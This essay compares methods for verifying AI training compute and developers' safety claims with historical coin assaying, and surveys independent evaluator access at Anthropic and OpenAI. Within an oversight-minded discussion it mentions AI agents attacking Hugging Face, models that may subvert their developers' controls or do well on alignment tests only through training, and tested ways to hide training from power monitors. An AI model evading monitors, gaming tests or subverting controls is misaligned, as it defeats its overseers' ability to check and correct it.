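In OVIG, a customer pays a provider to train a model and a committee checks the work. The provider puts down a deposit, which it loses if it fails the check. If cheating would save the provider $20 and the committee would catch it 5% of the time, the provider must stand to lose more than $400 for cheating to be unprofitable. The same reasoning applies to a legal threshold. If an inspector had a 5% chance of catching a false declaration, a fine of 3% of turnover would deter only a developer that expected to gain less than about 0.16% of turnover.

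OVIG doesn't keep the model or data secret, which rules it out for most sealed models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay to fine-tune a sealed model. The provider records hashes at intervals, and the customer later chooses which parts to check. Secure hardware at the provider's site repeats those parts and reports only whether they match.

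This hardware is too slow and has too little memory to do the whole job. Running all the training inside it took 31 times as long even for a small image model. AFTUNE therefore divides the work into pieces that fit, each covering a group of steps and a group of layers (the successive stages of calculation in a model). The provider has to store a lot of intermediate results. For the largest model, 2,048 training examples produced 179 to 304 gigabytes, so a million similar examples would need roughly 90 to 150 terabytes.

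Jin and colleagues advise customers to start checking only after the provider has sent all its hashes. If they check during training, the provider can watch when the secure hardware is busy and learn which parts they tend to check.

Training Witnesses puts more of the work on the developer. A program running beside the training software takes a fingerprint of the model weights at every update. Each number in the fingerprint combines many weights, so a change must be spread across many weights to leave the fingerprint intact. The program also replays 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and records all of this in a certificate that anyone can check with little computation. At that rate, a trainer who falsified 300 updates would escape the replays 5% of the time, but one who falsified a single update would escape them 99% of the time.

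| | Liu and Sharma | Su and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Anyone with the certificate | A committee | The customer, through secure hardware |
| What the checker must trust | That the trainer can't alter or imitate the disguised checking program | Most of the committee, and whoever set the limits | The secure hardware and the published hash of the starting model |
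| Cost | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 14.3% more computation, including checks on 5% of segments | 11% to 36% more training time for language models, before any checks |
| Largest model tested | 2.02 billion weights | 4 billion weights | 14 billion weights |

These overheads are low enough to be practical, but the tests were small. Su and colleagues measured overhead while training only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights. Liu and Sharma measured it over 100 million tokens. For their largest model, that is about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP by the 6ND approximation, and the EU's threshold is about eight million times higher.

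Of the three, only Training Witnesses covers training from scratch. A check on fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so it doesn't verify the compute used to train that model.

Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative that needs no sampling. They let an inspector confirm that a computation was correct without seeing the data or model weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step and then combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. The obstacle is the time needed to generate the proofs. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes of extra computation to prove a single token of output from a model with 13 billion weights.

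### Compute that the developer did not declare

All these methods test a run that the developer has described, so they can't show that the developer ran nothing else. A perfect replay of a declared run of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would not reveal that a second, larger model was being trained elsewhere.

Undeclared work can also count toward the declared model's total. The EU's guidelines include the compute used to generate private training text, but a replay starts from the finished text, so it doesn't check that compute. The developer would have to declare the text generation as a separate job and let the inspector check that too.

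Baker and colleagues therefore divide the problem into four parts. The inspector has to confirm that:

- the declared work really happened
- it complied with the rules
- the known data centres did no other large jobs
- there are no large hidden data centres

A developer can cheat by defeating only the weakest of these checks, so even an excellent replay system is of little use if nobody has counted the chips.

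### Making the chip-hours add up

An inspector cannot directly observe that no training run took place, but can test the claim indirectly using a method researchers call compute accounting. The inspector adds up all the computation the chips could have done, subtracts what they demonstrably did, and sees whether the remainder is large enough to matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as showing that too few chip-hours are left for a violation.

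Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips and the inspector examines a 90-day period, or 21.6 million chip-hours. At the Commission's rated speed and 40% utilisation, one chip-hour provides 1.42 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training run of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 5.6 million |
| Answering customers' queries | 12.0 million |
| Idle or under repair | 2.0 million |
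| Unexplained | 2.0 million |
| **Total** | **21.6 million** |

The unexplained hours could have provided about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, too little for a separate secret run above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. But if the developer had used those hours to train the declared model further, that model's total would be 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over the threshold.

The result also depends on utilisation, which only the developer knows well. If the chips actually ran at 50%, the declared run needed only 4.5 million chip-hours. The developer could have used the other 1.1 million for another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without leaving a gap in the accounts. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume developers used their chips efficiently. An honest but inefficient developer could not then account for all its chip-hours, so they also suggest offering such developers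 technical help.

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company already has many of these figures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which each cloud company would calculate every customer's compute from its allocation logs and billing records. A customer could evade this by dividing its work among several companies, so the companies would need a way to share information. The method also can't help much when a developer owns the data centre and keeps the logs itself.

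### Watching the power and the network

An inspector who doesn't trust the logs can measure the chips' power use from outside. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat the same sequence of calculations together, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for finding this rhythm in simulated power readings. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

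They then tried eight ways of hiding training. The only one that worked was to vary the work done in each training step by extreme amounts. This concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model this way also took 93% to 267% more compute. An operator with limited spare chip-hours might not have enough for that.

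Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured current with a coil placed around a chip's power supply. Software learned the current patterns of idling and answering queries, then flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. The test was small, with 23.4 hours of recordings, but it was realistic in that the software had no examples of cheating to learn from.

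This method fails if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the reference recording, because the software then classifies training as normal and later raises no alarm. An impure trial plate misleads an assayer in the same way.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody had systematically tested whether software for classifying jobs could withstand deliberate evasion. Kimpson's two studies have since begun to address the second problem, but the first remains, since an operator could declare a climate simulation and train a model instead. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) states that a power meter can't confirm that the declared work ran, so inspectors need both meters and replays.

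*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another option, in which the inspector hashes and timestamps all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. If asked later, the operator must show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. These records are closer to the pyx than a developer's own checkpoints are, because the inspector collects them while the work is going on. They can't reveal a data centre that the operator never declared.

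Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to make secret training impractical. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer text queries send out very little. An inspector could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything else. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code.

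### Receipts from the chips

The most direct record would be a receipt, signed by the chip, stating which program, data and starting model weights it had used to produce a result. This extends attestation, which shows what a processor is running now, to a model's history. Baker and colleagues note that developers have already built a limited version.

Genuine receipts don't prove that the record is complete, since a developer could delete the receipts for a secret run. To prevent this, the chip's firmware would have to produce a receipt for every job and stop the owner from deleting any.

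*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. Opening the case erases the secret key used to sign receipts. The second processors could combine their records into a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train, without revealing the exact amount. They could also produce a statement that nobody had trained a model above a compute threshold on a given set of chips.

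For this to be convincing, the hardware has to resist tampering by its owner, who has physical access to it and may have a government's help. Current chips are unlikely to do so, since Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, at about $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues think separate devices attached to existing chips would be easier to secure, although they would give less exact information.

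### What inspectors could use now

Every method has gaps, so Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts of the problem.

| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of each job | Chips' security is probably too weak |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
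| Power meters and other sensors, with replays | Physical measurements that match the declared work | Nobody can yet calculate compute precisely from the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal group may keep a secret |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

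They think people could probably cheat the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need no new technology. A large training project involves many possible witnesses. For example, Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini models listed 1,254 contributors. That protection would weaken if AI took over more of the work and fewer people knew what a developer was doing.

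In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They were more hopeful about sealed cases like those Petrie and colleagues describe, and estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security.

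The systems tested in 2026 show that replay has moved from proposal to working software, at least for small models. Liu and Sharma have opened a public leaderboard where researchers can submit certified training runs. An earlier pilot by the UK AI Security Institute, with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, used secure hardware for confidential safety tests but didn't measure training compute.

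Physical inspection could start immediately if governments allowed it. Scher and Thiergart suggest sending inspectors to count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. The chip count alone limits how much compute a developer could have used. In 90 days, 500 H100s running constantly at their full 8-bit speed could perform about 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the EU's threshold. But a developer can train one model across several sites, so inspectors would have to count the chips at all of them.

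## Who sets the standard and who does the testing

Inspectors who count chips can determine whether a developer could have exceeded a legal threshold, but someone else has to set the threshold. Coin assayers likewise did not set the standard they tested against. They compared the mint's coins with a trial plate, so an accurate assay showed only whether the coins matched the plate. If the plate was wrong, or the ruler had deliberately lowered the standard, an assayer could test accurately and still pass coins with far less silver than people expected.

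### Henry VIII lowers the standard

The Royal Mint Museum holds a series of English trial plates that begins in 1477. One silver plate from Henry VIII's reign contains less than 800 parts silver per thousand, compared with 925 for sterling. The museum takes it as a sign of how far officials had formalised the debasement of the coinage. An honest jury that tested coins made to that standard against the plate would have found that the coins matched it.

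Henry VIII had already reduced the silver in the penny by a ninth in 1526, making the coin lighter but keeping the alloy at sterling. Munro (2010), in *The Coinages and Monetary Policies of Henry VIII (r. 1509-1547)*, regards this as defensive. By then clipping, wear and counterfeiting had probably reduced the silver in circulating coins by more than a tenth, and the mint kept only 2.2% of what it struck. The Great Debasement, which began in May 1542, was a way to pay for wars with France and Scotland.

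Even the mint's instructions for 1542 made the new standard hard to work out. They called for a 12-ounce pound made from 10 ounces of sterling silver and 2 ounces of alloy. Sterling is 7.5% copper, so 10 ounces of it contain 9.25 ounces of silver, which makes the new metal 771 parts per thousand silver. Some twentieth-century historians took the instructions to mean 10 ounces of pure silver, which gives 833. Another mint document describes the new metal as having 2 ounces more alloy than sterling, which gives 758.

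The historian Christopher Challis suggested that officials may have chosen ambiguous wording to disguise the extent of the debasement. Munro prefers 771 because, at 758, the mint would have offered merchants less for their silver in 1544 than in 1542, and a debasement attracted silver only if the mint raised the price it paid. The museum's plate fits either figure, as well as the standard of 1544.

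The later steps were much larger. The table uses Munro's figures, and its last column is the share of the new coins that the mint kept instead of paying to whoever supplied the silver.

| Date | Fineness (parts per thousand) | Silver per penny of face value (grams) | Share the mint kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1526 | 925 | 0.639 | 2.2% |
| May 1542 | 771 | 0.499 | 16.7% |
| May 1544 | 750 | 0.486 | 18.1% |
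| March 1545 | 500 | 0.324 | 41.7% |
| April 1546 | 333 | 0.216 | 61.1% |
| January 1549 | 667 | 0.216 | Unknown |
| April 1549 | 500 | 0.216 | 50.0% to 52.8% |
| April 1551 | 250 | 0.108 | 58.3% |
| October 1551 | 921 | 0.477 | 1.7% |
| November 1560 | 925 | 0.480 | 2.5% |

In January 1549, under Henry's son Edward VI, the mint doubled the fineness of its coin but halved the weight of a penny's worth. A test of fineness alone would have shown a great improvement, though a penny's worth of coin contained the same amount of silver as before. A test of weight alone would have been just as misleading between 1542 and 1546, when the penny stayed at 10 grains while its silver fell by more than half.

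Merchants kept bringing silver because the mint paid more pennies for it. In 1526, a merchant got £2.38 in new coin for a Troy pound of pure silver. In April 1546, a merchant got £2.80, and the mint kept £4.40. The £2.80 contained only about 39% of the silver the merchant had handed over, but the merchant still gained if sellers kept accepting pennies at close to their old value. Munro finds that prices rose less than the coins' loss of silver would suggest, so merchants kept some of the gain. Challis estimates that the mints made a profit of about £1,285,000 between 1542 and 1551. Taxation raised £976,000 between 1544 and 1551.

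The economists Arthur Rolnick, François Velde and Warren Weber questioned this account of why merchants cooperated in a 1996 article on what they called the debasement puzzle. They argued that old and new coins circulated side by side in the Middle Ages, and that people valued them by weight at least some of the time. If people priced coins by their metal content, merchants had nothing to gain from bringing silver to the mint, yet debasements drew in unusually large amounts of it. But people could not have priced the debased pennies of the 1540s by weight alone.

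Any goldsmith with a furnace could have detected the copper in a coin of 1546 by cupelling it alongside a check of pure silver. The assay would have shown a fineness of about 333 parts per thousand, whatever the official plate contained. A trial against the plate tested only whether the mint had followed the king's orders.

### Newton disputes a trial plate

A plate could also be wrong by accident. Newton blamed such an error for the deficiency in his gold coins at the trial of 21 August 1710. In *Report of Sir Isaac Newton to the Lords Commissioners*, which he drafted by the following March, he wrote that the current plate, made in 1707, was finer than its predecessor "by about a quarter of a grain". He thought the predecessor was slightly too fine as well.

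The grain here is probably the one assayers used, a fraction of a carat, which is a twenty-fourth part of the metal. It is almost certainly not the troy grain used for weighing coins, because a quarter of a troy grain in a pound is about 4 parts in 100,000, which no assayer of the time could have detected. With four assayers' grains to the carat, a quarter of a grain is 2.6 parts per thousand. Munro warns that English documents sometimes count 12 grains to the carat, which would make it 0.9 parts per thousand.

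On the first reading, the error mattered a good deal. Newton's remedy for gold, the deviation the mint was allowed, was 40 troy grains per pound, or 6.9 parts per thousand. If the plate was 2.6 parts per thousand too fine, coins of exactly 22 carats would have seemed 2.6 parts too poor, and the mint would have used up three-eighths of its allowance even though its coins were correct.

Newton traced the problem to the gold used to make the plates. Refiners sold "fine gold" as 24 carats, but by his assays some of it was a quarter of a grain better or worse, and careful refining could produce gold almost half a grain finer than 24 carats. Although 24 carats should mean pure gold, the trade's assays presumably counted gold as 24 carats when it still contained a little silver. Someone who mixed 22 parts of unusually fine gold with 2 parts of alloy would therefore have made a plate that was too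 fine.

He proposed one standard for gold and another for silver, for coins, plate and ingots throughout Great Britain. Officials would set both by the assay the market already used. The Exchequer would then keep them so that future juries could copy them when making new plates. Any error would at least have stayed the same from one plate to the next.

The proposal was sensible, but Newton had a stake in it, because the plate had made his coins look poor. A jury tested his complaint three years later, on 7 August 1713. According to a mint note published by The Newton Project, the jurors assayed the gold plates of 1660, 1688 and 1707 and reported that all three were 22 carats fine and agreed with one another. Either Newton was wrong, or the jury's assays were too coarse to show a difference of two or three parts per thousand.

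Officials nevertheless went back to the 1688 plate for the trial of 1716, and no reason is recorded. The choice made no difference if the jury of 1713 was right. But if Newton was right, the older plate favored him by the equivalent of 15 troy grains per pound, and the jury's one-word result, "Standard", depended partly on which plate officials had fetched from the Treasury.

### Who judged the coins

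Outsiders had examined the coinage since at least 1248, when Henry III's government had twelve goldsmiths, who knew how to assay, do it together with twelve citizens of London, who had to use the money. Officials also summoned 24 jurors in 1716, according to the record published by Newton and the Mint. The jurors swore an oath before lords of the Privy Council (the monarch's advisers) and signed the verdict.

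These jurors were independent of the mint master but not of the crown, which supplied the plates, the weights and the court. This arrangement worked reasonably well when the master was the one who might cheat, because his contract fixed the standard in advance and he could not refuse the trial.

During the Great Debasement, the crown both guaranteed the coins and profited from making them worse. A jury could have reported a mint master who went below the king's new standard, but it had no power over the standard itself. People who held the coins had no enforceable contract with the crown.

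The law also limited what people could do for themselves. Munro quotes a statute of 1504 that made the king's silver coins current at face value unless someone had clipped or otherwise damaged them. In 1526 a royal proclamation removed the fixed values of many foreign gold coins, because they varied in fineness and ordinary people could not judge them. Buyers and sellers could then agree on any value for those coins, but they were still supposed to accept the king's undamaged silver at face value.

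### Faulty questions in a benchmark

A benchmark's scoring rules serve the same purpose as a trial plate, and they are often wrong. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found about 30% of the tasks faulty.

Suppose that a faulty task is one whose tests demand something the instructions never mention. A programmer who follows the instructions will fail it, however good they are. If such tasks make up a share b of the benchmark, and a model solves a share p of the sound tasks, then:

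score = (1 − b) × p

With b at 30%, even a perfect model would score only 70%. Yet the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%. If that part had the same share of faulty tasks, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the faulty ones. Some may have had the opposite fault, with tests so loose that wrong answers passed. On others, the model may have guessed the missing requirement or remembered it from its training data.

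Faults of this kind can reverse a ranking. If 30% of the tasks are faulty, a model that solves 80% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones scores 56%. A weaker model that solves only 70% of the sound tasks, but was trained on the original solutions to half of the faulty ones and passes those too, scores 64% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5). An error in a trial plate was less harmful because it shifted every coin's result by the same amount, which left their ranking unchanged.

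OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so the company had an interest in the outcome of its audit, just as Newton had an interest in the fineness of the plate. Either complaint could still be right. Outsiders can check a complaint about a public benchmark by comparing each task's instructions with its tests and running the reference solution. If the tasks are private, only the owner and people it invites can do this.

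### Developers that set their own limits

Testers have no agreed benchmark for whether a model might act against the people in charge of it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers it premature to talk of "auditing" this risk, because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Developers do report scores on tests of alignment, meaning how far a model pursues the aims its developer intended, but it is hard to tell whether their training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

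Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is more hopeful. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute each of a developer's specific safety claims. An example from Apollo's current work is the claim that training did not encourage a model to subvert its developer's controls. A specific claim gives evaluators something to test, as a coin's stamp did for assayers. Evaluators still have to agree on what evidence would refute the claim, and Cotra thinks this agreement is missing.

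Developers also decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of the company's thresholds since its previous report. One concerns AI that automates AI research, and the other new biological and chemical weapons. If a company can move a limit as its models approach it, their staying under it is weak evidence of safety. The company may still have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as a better understanding of the risk.

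Wording can also matter when a measurement is close to the limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up its research. In the public version, Anthropic described the effect as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

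METR read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

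In September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside safety assessors to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A developer knows a lot about where its systems might fail, so its suggestions are useful, but assessors who keep to them could miss a problem that the developer has overlooked or would prefer not to discuss.

### What evaluators may see and publish

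To check claims like these, an evaluator needs much more access than an API account provides, and developers currently decide who gets that access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic expects evaluators to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, to hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and not to depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to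 Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, are working with the company.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, each with its own terms: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and can set its own priorities within the access it gets.

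| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
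| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

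Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) were particularly concerned about evaluators' limited contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its evaluators have to tell OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. That rule might well deter employees from reporting bad news.

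OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The pilots have just begun, so nobody knows yet how often the restrictions will hinder the assessors.

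Money is less of a problem with Transluce, because neither it nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will pay for the computing and provide devices and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable checks for people who will handle trade secrets. But unlike a jury at the Trial of the Pyx, which did not need the mint master's invitation to return, Transluce depends on OpenAI's goodwill for further access, including a fuller assessment that the two plan for early 2027.

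### What METR found and the public could not see

METR published its review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment in October, but did the work before the new access began. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report and describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording after Anthropic commented, but none of its conclusions.

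Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. It makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which is not an independent reviewer.

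Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so their reason for agreeing with Anthropic weakens with each more capable model. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

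The public could not check one important part of this, because Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

When METR got more access, it learned more but could publish less of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders who can't see it can't tell whether they would interpret it as METR did.

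Both assessments show that Anthropic's unpublished evidence was less reassuring than its public statements. The public knows this only because Anthropic let METR see the evidence and report the difference, which other developers might not have allowed.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have better reasons for secrecy than a mint did. Publishing a guinea's fineness did not help forgers, who still needed the gold. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. It told METR that the redactions in the October assessment were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

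That last reason is hard to dismiss, because METR was investigating whether AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a detailed account of how Anthropic achieved this could help its competitors do the same. But the redactions would also protect Anthropic's lead, so the company would have wanted them even if it didn't care about safety. An outsider can't distinguish the two motives by looking at a redacted paragraph.

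A similar argument supports OpenAI's principle, reported by Constantin, that developers should have time to fix what assessors find before it is published. If an assessor finds a way around a safeguard, publishing it immediately would help attackers before it helped anyone else. A delay with an end date harms the public much less than a permanent redaction.

Evaluators have tried to reduce the harm from secrecy by reporting what was withheld. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Transluce will report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can hear complaints about access or redactions. That committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it is more independent than the company's managers but less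 independent than a regulator.

OpenAI's four groups are mostly studying different questions, so if one makes a mistake, the others are unlikely to find it. The most useful addition would be a second evaluator who saw the same unredacted evidence and reached a conclusion separately, as a second assayer could by testing another piece of the same ingot.

### What a false claim costs

A mint master's contract tied the jury's findings to his accounts, so light coins could cost him money. Transluce's published terms include no comparable penalty. If Transluce shows that one of OpenAI's alignment tests doesn't work, OpenAI may be embarrassed, but Transluce can't fine the company or delay a model. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

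Some false claims carry legal penalties. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of turnover for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to an official request, which would be up to $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty for large developers is at most $1 million per violation.

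Neither rule is aimed at an inflated benchmark score in an advertisement. A customer or a consumer protection agency could challenge such a score under ordinary misleading-advertising law, but would have to show that the claim was false. If the model is sealed, the developer would hold much of the evidence.
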